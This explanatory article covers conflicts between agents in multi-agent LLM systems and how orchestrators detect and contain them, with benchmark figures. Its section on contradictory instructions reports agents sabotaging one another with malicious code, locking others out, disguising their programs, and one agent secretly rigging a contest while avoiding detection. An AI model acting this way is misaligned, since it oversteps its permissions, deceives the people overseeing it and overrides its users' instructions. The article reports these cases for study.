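# Interaction uncertainty in multi-agent LLM systems: how agents' actions conflict, clash and oscillate, and how orchestrators contain it

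## What interaction uncertainty is

Interaction uncertainty is unpredictability in the outcome of a multi-agent system that comes from the agents reacting to one another, not from any one agent's reasoning. The combined result can fail even if every agent does its own task correctly, because agents may overwrite each other's work, build on incompatible assumptions, or keep undoing each other's changes. *Managing Uncertainty in LLM-based Multi-Agent System Operation* (Zhang, Yue and He, 2026) uses the term in a framework for software that helps cardiologists read heart ultrasound scans. The same problem can arise wherever several agents work at once on the same codebase, server cluster or document.

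### Agents, orchestrators and shared state

An agent here is a large language model that pursues a task by reading from and acting on its surroundings. The model handles only text, so a wrapper program called the harness connects it to everything else. The model's output can include tool calls, which are requests to do something such as open a file, run a command or query a database. The harness carries out these requests and adds the results to the model's context, which is the running record of instructions, results and the model's own output. The model then uses the longer context to produce its next request. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop as a division of labour in which the model proposes tool calls and the harness checks permissions and executes them.

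*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent can observe or change things outside its context only through tool calls. When an agent reads a file, a copy of the content enters its context and stays there unchanged. If another agent then edits the file, the first agent keeps reasoning from the old copy until it rereads the file or receives a message about the change.

An orchestrator is the program, model or both that assigns work to agents and sets the rules for how they interact. Typically, a planning model splits a goal into subtasks and the orchestrator hands these to worker agents, often several at once to save time. The workers then interact through shared state, which is anything more than one agent can read or change, such as files, databases, running services and message boards.

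State differs a good deal in how easily anyone can watch or repair it. Mraz and colleagues distinguish three scopes:

| Scope | Examples | Who can observe it | What can be undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-local | context, unsaved files | that agent only | files, from a snapshot; nobody can regenerate the same context |
| Orchestrator | plan, task status | the orchestrator | everything, since the orchestrator owns and logs it |
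| External | repositories, databases, web services | everyone with access | only staged changes; others need a compensating action |

They criticize most current orchestrators for tracking control flow (which task runs after which) but neglecting data flow (what each task reads and writes). Such an orchestrator can confirm that task 1 finished before task 2 began, but has no record that task 2 relied on something task 1 deleted.

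### Why the world changes while an agent thinks

Conventional programs also share files and databases, and engineers have worked for decades to keep those programs from interfering with each other. Agents differ mostly in timing. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which argues for bringing database-style controls to agent systems, puts the model's thinking at seconds to minutes and a simple tool call at milliseconds. While one agent is thinking, other agents can change the shared files several times.

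Logs of real use support the claim for the typical step, but not for the average. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. In the median step, the model generated text for 4.9 seconds and the tools ran for 0.1 seconds. On average, however, tools took longer than generation, 16.8 seconds against 11.5, because a few calls were very slow. Calls of more than a minute made up 4% of all calls and 85% of total tool time. *AgentCgroup* (2026) found a similar pattern across types of action: reading or editing a file took under half a second, a shell command four to six seconds on average, and a whole task five to eleven minutes. The balance between generation and tool time also depends on the work. In the benchmarks that *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) covers, the model's computation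 took 71–98% of running time, compared with about 41% of response time in the *TraceLab* logs.

So "milliseconds" is fair for a file edit but wrong for a test suite. An agent is exposed to other agents' changes for the whole interval between reading something and acting on it, so a slow test run adds to the exposure just as thinking does. In the logs of Zhu and colleagues, the median request took 38 seconds and the mean was 4.3 minutes. Suppose, for illustration, that other agents change something this agent relies on once every ten minutes on average, at random moments. The chance of at least one such change in an interval of *T* minutes is then 1 − e^(−*T*/10), or about 6% for the median request and 35% for one of average length.

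Two examples from Yang and colleagues show what can happen in the interval. In the first, agent A reads a file of helper functions, `utils.py`, and starts writing `main.py`, which will import the function `f_A`. Meanwhile, agent B tidies up `utils.py` and renames `f_A` to `func_A`. A then saves `main.py` with an import that no longer works. A has relied on a stale read, a value that another agent changed after A read it. B did nothing wrong either, since no file called `f_A` when B renamed it.

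In the second example, both agents edit `utils.py`. A speeds up one function and B fixes a bug in another. Both start from the same version and write the complete file back, so whichever saves last replaces the other's change with the old code. This is called a lost update, and neither agent sees an error. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a real case. Sixteen agents had worked well on separate failing tests, then moved on to one large job, compiling the Linux kernel. They all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes.

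Database engineers judge such runs by whether they are serializable, meaning that the result equals that of running the same agents one after another, in some order. In the renamed function example, if B goes first, A reads the new name and imports it correctly. If A goes first, B finds `main.py` already calling the function and can update the call along with the name. The broken import matches neither result, so the run was not serializable. The run with the lost update was not serializable either, because both orders would have kept both improvements.

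### The definition and its place among other uncertainties

Zhang and colleagues first divide uncertainty by its source into two kinds. Epistemological uncertainty comes from limited or imperfect knowledge, and better data, models or reasoning can in principle reduce it. They sort it into uncertainty about the model, the data, the inference drawn from them and the interpretation of the result. Ontological uncertainty lies in the system or its environment and remains even for an observer with complete information.

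Interaction uncertainty is one of three kinds of reality-based uncertainty. The other two are aleatory uncertainty, which is physical randomness such as the noise in an ultrasound signal, and architectural morphing, which is change in the system's structure while it runs, such as switching between a model for adults and one for children. Interaction uncertainty arises where a system meets people, organisations or other AI agents whose behaviour it does not control. The definition covers more than software agents, and the paper's example is a cardiologist and an AI system whose joint diagnosis develops as they repeatedly influence each other.

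Three dynamics produce it:

- Reciprocal feedback: an action by the system prompts other agents to adapt, and their adaptation changes what the system does next.
- Strategic interdependence: the outcome for each agent depends on how the others react to its actions or outputs.
- Decentralised coordination: no agent sees or controls the whole, so overall behaviour results from many local decisions.

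From these they derive what they call strategic irreducibility, the strong claim that behaviour emerging from mutually adaptive decisions "cannot be decomposed into independent or centrally analyzable behaviours". In practice, this means that testing each agent alone does not show that the group will work. Agents A and B, for example, would each have passed any individual test of their work on `utils.py`. They also claim that a central analyst could not work out the behaviour of the whole, but they argue this from definition and do not prove it.

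### Four signs and four responses

Zhang and colleagues list four signs of interaction uncertainty in their framework: conflicting actions, incompatible assumptions, concurrency conflicts and unstable feedback loops. They don't define these signs, but two coding agents working on the same repository are enough to illustrate each one.

Conflicting actions are changes that cannot both take effect as written. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents extending the same function. One adds an option to select fields, the other adds an option for compact output, and both put their new option in the same argument position. Two separate parameters would satisfy both requests, but neither agent has a reason to write both while it knows only its own request.

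Incompatible assumptions are harder to spot because they don't cause a merge conflict. In another example from Mediratta and colleagues, one agent writes a lookup function that returns a list, while the other writes code that calls the function and expects a dictionary. The edits merge cleanly, but the two pieces of code don't work together.

The stale read and the lost update are concurrency conflicts. They depend on timing, so the same two agents with the same instructions might finish without trouble in another run. The clash over the argument position doesn't depend on timing, since it can occur even if the agents take turns.

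An unstable feedback loop can arise when one agent has a standing job to delete unused code while another builds a feature in stages. The builder adds a helper function that nothing calls yet. The cleaner deletes it, the builder restores it, and the cleaner deletes it again on its next sweep. Both agents are reacting sensibly to what they find. Loops can also turn hostile. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents with contradictory orders wrote scripts that repeatedly killed one another's processes.

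The signs overlap. The broken import results from a concurrency conflict but appears as an incompatible assumption, and an operator who sees only the failed import cannot tell which description will help fix it.

Zhang and colleagues also list four responses, without matching them to particular signs. The orchestrator can enforce coordination constraints, such as a rule that only one agent may edit `utils.py`. It can introduce arbitration, so that a designated component or person decides which version of the function's arguments takes effect. It can limit concurrency or execution rates, by making one agent wait or by running the cleaner once a day. It can also restructure the interaction, for example by having the cleaner send proposals to the builder instead of editing the builder's files. If automated handling cannot reduce the risk enough, the framework calls for escalating the decision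 to a higher-level agent or a human.

In all four responses, the orchestrator "adapts how agents interact, rather than what they reason about". The framework handles doubts about an agent's reasoning with other tools, including demands for more evidence, longer deliberation and a second opinion from a critic agent. None of those would have saved the import in `main.py`, because A's reasoning was sound given the file it had read. Mraz and colleagues similarly describe a team of coding agents in which some update their code against an old version of a component and two others overwrite each other's changes in one file. They argue that a better model would have prevented neither failure.

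The principle is sound for stale reads and lost updates, but less clear-cut for the other signs. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had pairs of coding agents build compatible features in overlapping code and let them message each other. Agents still misjudged what their partners planned or had seen, and some broke explicit promises about where their code would join. These interaction failures are also failures to reason about a partner, so a more capable model might well reduce them.

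### What the framework leaves open

Zhang and colleagues do not measure any of the four responses. They mention improved reliability and diagnosability in the ultrasound system in their abstract, but the paper contains no experiment, no comparison with a system that lacks the framework, and no figures for cost or delay. It also gives no threshold at which a feedback loop counts as unstable and no procedure for deciding when to use arbitration rather than limit concurrency. The paper offers a vocabulary and a design proposal based on one medical application. Builders can use it as a checklist of what to look for, but they need other sources for methods and results.

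Researchers also disagree about what kind of problem interaction uncertainty is. Zhang and colleagues treat all reality-based uncertainty as irreducible, in which case an operator can only bound it and manage the remainder. Yang and colleagues argue that many apparent coordination failures are ordinary concurrency faults, which database and systems engineers have long known how to control. Mraz and colleagues likewise want a deterministic component to record what agents read and write, and to provide guarantees that hold however the models behave.

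The two positions are closer than they look. Checking that a file has not changed since an agent read it is enough to stop A and B from overwriting each other, even if nobody can predict how their edits will interleave. To that extent, the lost update is an engineering fault. But a serializable run can still end in several ways. Ten agents can run one after another in 3,628,800 different orders, and any of their results meets the standard, whether good or bad. When Mediratta and colleagues had two agents take turns on the same code, which rules out simultaneous edits, the pair satisfied both requests in only around half of the cases. Some of that shortfall is due to lack of skill, since a single agent given both requests also failed on some tasks, but the rest cannot be due to timing.

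## Detecting conflicts and loops, and testing for them

*MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, found that faulty runs often finish with no hard error signal, and that language models acting as judges disagreed about what had caused the failures. The lost update in `utils.py` also produces no error. To find such failures, an operator needs records of how the agents' actions interacted and tests that deliberately provoke clashes.

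### What to record

The most useful record is each action's footprint, meaning the set of things a tool call reads and the set it changes. The orchestrator should also store the version of everything an agent reads, either as a counter that rises with each change or as a code computed from the content. For the function that agent B renamed while agent A was using it, the log might look like this:

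| Time | Agent | Action | Reads | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | A | opens `utils.py` | `utils.py`, version 1 | nothing |
| 0:20 | B | opens `utils.py`, searches for callers of `f_A` | `utils.py`, version 1; all files, no callers found | nothing |
| 0:25 | B | saves the renamed function | nothing | `utils.py`, now version 2 |
| 1:10 | A | saves the new program | nothing | `main.py`, now version 1 |

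When A saves `main.py`, it has last read version 1 of `utils.py`, but the current version is 2. A program can detect this by comparing the version numbers, without understanding any code. B's search also matters, even though it found nothing, because the rename was safe only while no file called `f_A`. A log that lists only the files an agent opened would miss this dependency.

Footprints are easy to get from file tools, since the request contains the path, but harder to get from shell commands. One test script may read hundreds of files and write to a database, so the harness must either trace what the command touches or assume that it touches everything it can access. The assumption takes less work but causes false alarms.

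Agents should also state the assumptions behind a change, for example that a lookup function returns a dictionary. The orchestrator cannot detect conflicting assumptions from version numbers if both agents read current files and changed different ones. It can compare the stated assumptions before merging and turn some of them into automatic checks, such as type checks.

The log should also include rejected actions. A rejected save doesn't change the shared state, so a history of only successful changes would show no sign of trouble even while an agent repeatedly fails to save its work.

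### Working out what an agent has read

Agents do not reliably declare what they have read. Khan (2026), in *S-Bus*, describes a server program that reconstructs it from network traffic. Agents fetch and save named pieces of shared state, called shards, over HTTP, the protocol that web browsers use. The procedure has four steps:

1. When an agent fetches a shard, S-Bus adds the shard's name and version to that agent's log.
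2. When the agent tries to save a shard, S-Bus compares the logged versions of the other shards with their current versions, and checks that the shard to be saved is still at the version the agent expects.
3. If any of them has changed, S-Bus rejects the save, and the agent must read again and redo its work.
4. Otherwise, S-Bus stores the new content and raises the version number.

In Khan's example, four agents fix a bug in the web framework Django. Two read a description of the database, and a third then switches the project to a different database product. Without the check, the first two would save a script and tests for the wrong database, and nobody would see an error.

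Khan examined the algorithm with a model checker, a program that works through every state that a small model of a system can reach. It found no violations in 20.8 million distinct states with three agents, or in another 2.8 million in a reduced model with four. The algorithm's central guarantee is that no save succeeds while a logged read of another shard is out of date. A machine-checked proof extends this guarantee to any number of agents, apart from one basic axiom about functions that Khan left unproved. These results cover the abstract algorithm; Khan tested the actual Rust program but did not prove that it matches the model. The version that runs on several servers also has a known gap of about 5 milliseconds when one server takes over from another.

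A more serious limit is that the server cannot observe an agent reusing text already in its context, because the agent does not fetch it again. In 8,400 logged steps by agents running GPT-4o-mini, 73.9% of references to shared items had no matching fetch in the same step. The share ranged from 51% to 84% across ten kinds of task.

Many of these hidden reads are less dangerous than the figure suggests, because S-Bus keeps the versions from earlier fetches and checks them at the next save. Over a whole session, its log covered 99.8% of the items that agents reported using. But those reports are unreliable. A human annotator judged that 49% of the claimed uses were not real, and a language model judge put the share at 32%. Khan therefore lowers the estimate of true coverage to below 70%. That correction is debatable, because false claims of use don't show that the log missed real ones. The bigger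 unknown is what agents use without naming it, for example when they paraphrase a database description or rely on another agent's summary. S-Bus does not track searches either, so B's search for callers of `f_A` would leave no entry.

### Fingerprints of shared state

A livelock is a state in which agents keep reacting to one another but make no progress. The builder that keeps restoring a helper function and the cleaner that keeps deleting it are in a livelock. It can be hard to see in their transcripts, because each agent sees only its own side and describes each round in different words. The builder reports fixing a missing function, while the cleaner reports removing dead code.

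Repetition inside a transcript is also a weak warning sign, because some repetition is a normal part of how agents explore. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), a study of agents carrying out investigations, found repeated steps in 71% of failed traces and 59% of successful ones with Gemini 3 Flash.

The shared state gives clearer evidence. A fingerprint is a short code computed from content so that equal contents give equal codes. If the orchestrator fingerprints the file after every change, the builder and the cleaner produce a sequence such as 41, 7c, 41, 7c, 41. The file is alternating between the same two versions, however different the agents' explanations sound.

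A single return to an earlier fingerprint is weak evidence of a loop, since an agent may have good reason to undo a bad change. Even several returns are not conclusive, because an agent's context grows between them and it may yet do something different, whereas a conventional program that returns to exactly the same state will repeat itself forever. A reasonable starting rule is to raise an alarm when an item returns to an earlier fingerprint for the second time and at least two agents made the changes in between.

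A fingerprint of the whole repository will almost never repeat while other agents are working, so it is better to fingerprint each file or function and leave out timestamps. If the builder words the helper slightly differently each time, even the file's fingerprint won't repeat, but a coarser one, such as the list of function names or the set of passing tests, would still catch the loop. If two agents push the number of servers back and forth in growing swings, from 10 to 12, then 8, then 15, no value recurs, so the orchestrator has to count reversals of direction instead.

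In a deadlock, agents wait for one another and none can proceed. To detect this, the orchestrator needs to record which agents are waiting for which others and look for a cycle. State fingerprints can't distinguish a deadlock from a single agent thinking, because the state stays constant in both cases.

### From symptom to cause

With these records, an operator can usually narrow a failure down to one of the four signs:

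| Symptom | Likely cause | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Two changes claim the same place, and the clash returns when agents take turns | conflicting actions | overlapping changes, each based on current versions |
| Changes merge cleanly, then fail where two agents' parts meet | incompatible assumptions | current versions everywhere, but contradictory stated assumptions |
| A change vanishes, or a failure appears in some runs only | concurrency conflict | a save based on a version that another agent had already replaced |
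| Work continues without progress, or a value swings back and forth | unstable feedback loop | returning fingerprints, frequent reversals, two or more agents changing one item |

The version numbers in the log show that the third row, not the second, applies to the broken import in `main.py`. Randomness in a single model can also cause a failure that appears only in some runs, so an operator should check the log before blaming timing.

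### Keeping a record of each problem

An alarm is easy to lose track of when several agents and people handle it. Zhang and colleagues propose storing every detected uncertainty as a structured record in a shared registry. They write the record as

*u*(*t*) = ⟨type, scope, *O*(*t*), *P*(*t*), *E*(*t*), *c*(*t*), *R*(*t*), *τ*, *U*↑(*t*), *U*↓(*t*)⟩

where (*t*) marks the parts that change as evidence arrives. For the renamed function, an orchestrator could fill it in as follows:

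| Part | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| type | kind of uncertainty | interaction uncertainty |
| scope | affected components or decisions | `main.py` and its merge |
| *O* | variability that nobody can remove | the order in which A and B finish |
| *P* | origin and validity over time | version check at 1:10 |
| *E* | evidence | A read version 1; version 2 is current |
| *c* | confidence | high |
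| *R* | operational risk | the program fails when it starts |
| *τ* | expiry | valid until A rereads `utils.py` |
| *U*↑ | upstream uncertainties it depends on | whether B's rename is final |
| *U*↓ | downstream uncertainties it affects | whether the tests of `main.py` mean anything |

The upstream and downstream links are the most useful part for a team of agents. If B withdraws the rename, the orchestrator can follow the links to every judgement that needs to be rechecked.

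A record starts as Detected when the system first detects a problem, and becomes Characterized once its type, severity and risk are filled in. Mitigated means that work to reduce or contain the uncertainty is still under way. The record then becomes Resolved if the remaining risk is acceptable, or Escalated if the risk stays high. An escalated record can return to Mitigated when new evidence arrives. Expired, a misleading name, means that someone has made a decision despite the remaining uncertainty and the record shows that they accepted it. If A's operator merges `main.py` under time pressure and plans to repair the import later, the record should end as Expired.

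Zhang and colleagues list schema checks, concurrency conflicts and feedback-loop patterns as triggers for a record, and treat frequent human overrides and repeated escalations as signs of a deeper problem. They do not give an algorithm for detecting any of these, so footprints and fingerprints would have to supply the triggers. Several agents may update the registry, so it needs the same version checks as any other shared file.

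### How common the failures are

Most published counts use categories that don't correspond neatly to the four signs. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduces MAST, a taxonomy of 14 failure modes, and applies it to 1,642 traces (logs of complete runs) from seven frameworks. Human raters reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect), but on only 15 traces. A language model labelled the full set, and its agreement with humans was 0.77. One group of modes, "inter-agent misalignment", made up 32.3% of the failures.

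MAST also reflects the systems it was derived from. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that those systems had a shared orchestrator and workspace. Some of MAST's failure modes, such as loss of the conversation history, depend on a shared process and do not arise when each agent holds its own context.

*Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that each held one slice of the data for an algorithmic task. The agents had to exchange information until all of them could submit the same correct answer. The researchers classified 301 runs, of which 153 succeeded. In 37.2% of all runs, an agent submitted before it had heard from enough of the others. In 29.9%, the agents submitted different answers, and in 28.6%, an agent had all the data it needed but miscalculated. These categories overlap. The success rates are dated because the benchmark used three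 open-weight models from 2025.

*Silo-Bench* also offers an easily measured warning sign, the number of rounds. Failed runs lasted 12.7 rounds on average and successful ones 8.3. Agents checked their results with one another in about 96% of failed runs and 99% of successful ones, so an operator can learn almost nothing about whether a run will succeed from seeing such checks in its transcript.

Ur Rehman, Kashif and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, collected 22,848 closed problem reports from developers across 21 projects and kept the 944 that concerned multi-agent problems. Orchestration and execution accounted for 22.0% of these, and memory and state for 14.7%. Concurrency in the narrow sense is one of ten types within orchestration, and was not the most frequent. The top two types had 62 and 40 reports, so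 concurrency had at most 40, or about 4% of the 944.

That ceiling probably understates the problem. Each report received only one label, and the researchers filed under "memory and state" a case in which updates from parallel agents were lost. People also report only what they notice, so any such collection probably contains few silent overwrites. However, 13.2% of the reports were feature requests rather than failures.

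Khan measured stale reads in an experiment where four agents designed a data pipeline together, each writing one part and reading all four. With the S-Bus check switched off but its counter still running, 590 of 639 saves relied on at least one stale read, compared with none of 638 with the check on. Khan attributes the high rate to the experiment making agents write at the same time, and did not measure how many of the stale reads damaged the design. The result shows that stale reads can be very common in a tightly connected task, but it does not give a general rate.

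A small sample of failed runs may be enough to show builders which failures are most common in their own systems. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 3,211 failed runs into 11 categories with 26 finer labels. Random samples of 50 runs contained all 11 categories and about 81% of the finer labels, but finding 99% of those labels took 2,000 runs.

### How much "misalignment" is a concurrency failure?

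Yang and colleagues attribute the misalignment in MAST to stale reads and inconsistent state. The 36.9% rate they cite comes from a subset of 210 traces, not the full set. Their attribution also fits poorly with the failures in the misalignment category. The largest part, 13.2% of all failures, is a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its own action, which can happen to an agent working alone. Another 6.8% are failures to ask for clarification. Stale reads may well explain some of the 1.9% in which an agent ignored another's input, for instance because a correction arrived too late. But the labels do not record versions or timing, so nobody can tell from the percentages whether this happened.

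Yang and colleagues also add the first two *Silo-Bench* figures together and report that missing synchronisation and conflicting states cause 67.1% of failures. But the two figures are shares of all 301 runs, including successful ones, and 67 runs appear in both. Counting each run once, 135 runs (45%) show at least one of the two problems. Among failed runs alone, the share would be higher, somewhere between 61% and 91%, so 67.1% may not overstate the problem.

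The causal claim is weaker. In *Silo-Bench*, agents work in synchronised rounds on slices of data that never change during a run. A rule that blocks submission until every agent has reported would prevent the early answers, so the concurrency reading is partly fair. But the agents were free to wait and misjudged whether they had enough information. Yang and colleagues limit their argument to agents that share changeable state, and accept that reasoning may be the bottleneck when agents have separate inputs.

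Khan similarly goes beyond the evidence, crediting Cemri and colleagues with the finding that consistency errors cause 23–31% of failures in the LangGraph framework. Their MAST dataset lists no LangGraph traces. The published figures therefore don't establish what share of failures concurrency causes, but an operator can measure it in a particular system by running the same work with and without overlap between agents.

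### Comparing concurrent runs with serial ones

To test whether a run is serializable, the operator saves a copy of the environment and runs the agents at the same time, then restores the copy for each possible order and runs them one after another. The operator should compare properties of the results, such as whether both improvements to `utils.py` survive, whether all imports work, and whether the tests pass. Comparing the text is pointless because the same agent writes different code each time.

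If a property fails only in the concurrent runs, that suggests a concurrency conflict. If it also fails in every serial order, the instructions or the agents' assumptions are probably incompatible, and locking files will not help. If it fails in only some serial orders, one task depends on another, and the orchestrator should enforce the correct order.

The number of orders to test rises steeply with the number of agents, from 2 for two agents to 24 for four and 120 for five. At eight minutes per task, running five agents through every order once takes 80 hours of agent time, and one pass is not enough because the models behave randomly. For larger teams, testers can limit testing to pairs of agents that touch the same items.

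Database engineers have long used a check that needs only the log and no extra runs. Whenever two agents act on the same item and at least one of them changes it, the check draws an arrow from the agent that acted first to the other. If the arrows form a closed loop, no serial order could have produced the same reads and writes. In the lost update, A read `utils.py` before B saved it, which gives an arrow from A to B. B also read the file before A saved it, which gives an arrow back. If the log omits some reads, the arrows they would give are absent, and the check can miss a loop. A loop it does find can be harmless if the final result happens to be right.

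### Switching off one agent at a time

Serial runs show whether overlap matters, but not which agents are responsible. To identify them, the operator repeats the run once for each agent with that agent switched off, and compares the failure rates. If the repeated deletion stops when either the cleaner or the builder is off, but continues when a third agent that writes documentation is off, then the builder and the cleaner form the loop.

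Removing an agent also removes its useful work and changes the other agents' timing. Replacing it with a stand-in that replays its recorded actions on schedule, without reacting to anything, avoids much of this. If the failure disappears with the stand-in, the agent's reactions were part of the cause.

The comparison needs more runs than people tend to expect. If the full team fails in 30% of runs and removing one agent cuts this to 10%, the operator needs about 62 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The comparison needs far fewer runs when a loop occurs in nearly every run.

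### Forcing a chosen interleaving

Some conflicts happen only with unlucky timing and may not show up in ordinary testing. If a conflict occurs in 6% of runs, there is a 54% chance that it won't appear in any of ten runs. Creating the bad timing on purpose is more efficient. A test harness lets agent A read `utils.py`, holds back A's next save, lets agent B rename a function in it, and then releases A's save. A sound system rejects the save or warns A that the file has changed.

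Testing every interleaving is rarely feasible, since two agents that make ten tool calls each can interleave them in 184,756 ways. Most of these orderings are equivalent. The ones worth forcing in a test place one agent's change between another agent's read and the action that relies on that read. Testers can use the footprint log to find where this could happen.

Khan used this approach to test S-Bus, injecting 9,304 saves that relied on outdated reads of other shards. None corrupted the shared state, but with the check disabled, 56–62% did. Forcing a conflict shows whether a safeguard works, but not how often the conflict would occur in normal use.

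### How many clean runs are enough

A few runs without a failure are weak evidence that the failure rate is low. If the true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% gives the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate after *n* runs without a failure, *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate may still be as high as |
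|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

For more than about 30 runs, 3/*n* is a good approximation, known as the rule of three. Khan uses it for the injected saves, where 3/9,304 gives an upper limit of 0.032%.

The formula assumes that each run starts afresh and that the tests resemble real use. Saves within one run are not independent evidence, because they share the same agents, task and timing. A new model version, a larger team or a heavier workload can change the failure rate, so the count should start again after any of these changes.

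No practical number of test runs can rule out rare failures, so the way a system is deployed has to limit the remaining risk. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, recommends staged testing. Organisations start with simulations and gradually increase the system's exposure to real consequences, while collecting evidence from benchmarks, observation and deliberate attempts to make the system fail. A team of coding agents might begin with simulated tools and forced interleavings, move to a copy of the real repository, and then propose changes that a person applies. The agents would then get permission to write, at first only to parts of the code where every change is easy to undo. If fingerprints recur or rejected saves become frequent at any stage, the team goes back to the previous one.

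## When agents hold incompatible goals or assumptions

If a team of agents still fails when its members take turns in any order, their goals or assumptions probably clash. This can happen in three ways:

| Case | Example | Can one result satisfy every instruction? | What resolves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory instructions | agents must rewrite one program in different languages | no | the people in charge change an instruction |
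| One message read differently | a heart rate is an emergency to one agent and normal to another | yes, if the agents share one meaning | someone supplies the missing context |
| Unstated design choices | one agent returns a list, another expects a dictionary | yes, often in several ways | the agents agree on one design |

An operator can identify contradictory instructions by asking whether a single competent agent could carry out all of them. If not, the agents can't satisfy every instruction, however long they discuss them. Otherwise, the conflict comes from dividing the work between agents that know different things.

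### Contradictory instructions

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on contradictory instructions, inspired by behaviour its researchers had seen in real deployments. Each run used three instances of the same Claude model, working through Claude Code on separate virtual machines. A fourth machine held a backend written in Python. The researchers told each agent to migrate this backend to another language, but gave each a different target. No agent knew at the start that the others existed. The researchers ran the experiment 120 times per model and observed each run for four hours.

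Every model tested got into a "turf war". The agents protected their own versions and sabotaged the others' work with increasingly aggressive malicious code. Some blocked the other agents' access to the machine, and some disguised their own programs as another agent's.

The researchers sorted the runs by how they ended:

- Force: one agent locked the others out.
- Passivity: all but one agent refused to take any further part.
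- Truce: all the agents agreed on a resolution, by standing down or in some other way.
- Not settled: the conflict was still open when the run ended.

Mythos 5 had the best outcomes, with 98% of its 120 runs ending in a truce. Most runs with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

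The agents escalated because, when their new versions were replaced, all the models quickly assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing them rather than that another worker had a different order. An agent that believes this has a reason to protect its version, for example by restoring it automatically or restricting access. The other agents take these defences for an attack and respond with stronger measures, and each round seems to confirm the hostile reading. The agents that stopped escalating had recognised that the others were following conflicting orders. In many of these runs, they apologised in commit messages or shared notes, removed their malicious code and asked for a person to intervene.

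Even an agent that considers the harm may decide that force is justified. One Mythos Preview agent described cutting off the others' access as "Very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues", then weighed this against an endless conflict that would leave the service unusable. A direct order to complete the migration makes that argument more tempting, because standing down means failing at the task.

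The 98% figure describes only how the runs ended, so it does not show that more capable models will solve the problem. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent first won by force, then reversed its actions, and the run ended in a truce. Anthropic concludes that Mythos-class models are not strictly better at settling such conflicts, as they often locked out the other agents before looking for a constructive solution. A more capable agent can find a way to take control sooner and use it, so skill at a task can make the conflict worse unless the agent also considers why the others are acting as they do. An operator comparing models should therefore record the most forceful action in each run as well as the ending.

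A truce may also fail to give the users what they asked for. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language performed best. The agent assigned the language Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and its reasoning included a warning not to be caught choosing them for that purpose. The other two agents accepted the result and abandoned their instructions. The contest ended the conflict, but no user had agreed to let the agents choose the language this way. (The next section deals with rules for choosing a winner.)

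The experiment shows what can happen in a demanding setup, but its rates may not carry over to other systems. All three agents ran the same model and had administrator rights on the shared machine. With narrower permissions, they could not have locked one another out so easily. None of the agents knew about the others at the start, so the results do not show how much advance notice would have helped.

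### One message read in two ways

Zhang and colleagues give a medical example of a conflict caused by different assumptions rather than contradictory orders. A general triage agent, which sorts patients by urgency, interprets a heart rate of 140 beats per minute as "critical". A paediatric agent interprets the same value as "normal" for a newborn. Both have the correct, current number, so a version check doesn't detect the conflict. But if the first agent calls an emergency team while the second plans routine care, the hospital gets two incompatible plans.

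Zhang and colleagues class this disagreement as semantic uncertainty, which better information can reduce. The missing information here is the patient's age. If the reading arrives as "140 beats per minute, age two days", with the normal range for that age, the triage agent has no reason to treat the value as an adult's. In their example of a scan report that mentions "increased chamber size", the importance of the finding also depends on age. An agent that summarises a patient's record before passing it on can drop this kind of context for all the others.

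Instructions can be as ambiguous as data. In *Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment*, Hu, Dong and colleagues (2025) describe self-driving vehicles that receive an alert to "slow down due to road conditions". One vehicle might slow slightly and another might slow to walking pace, although both are obeying the alert. A target speed would remove most of the ambiguity. They also note that agents may weigh goals differently, with one favouring performance and another safety. More precise wording won't settle that kind of dispute, because somebody has to decide which goal comes first.

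### Compatible tasks, incompatible designs

CooperBench, a benchmark by Khatua and colleagues, measures what happens when two agents' tasks are compatible but overlap. It contains 652 tasks based on 12 open-source libraries in four programming languages. In each task, two agents start from the same version of the code, and each must add one feature. Every group of features has a joint solution confirmed to pass all the tests, so the instructions never contradict one another. But in 77.3% of tasks, the separately written reference solutions conflict because they change overlapping code.

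Each agent sees only its own feature and works in its own copy of the code. It can message its partner at any time and take up to 100 actions. A program then merges the two sets of changes and runs the tests for both features. It uses a small model to resolve trivial merge conflicts, such as differences in indentation. The pair succeeds only if all the tests pass. For comparison, a single agent receives both features.

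| Model | Single agent succeeds | Pair succeeds | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% | 38% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% | 27% |
| All five | 32% | 17% | 46% |

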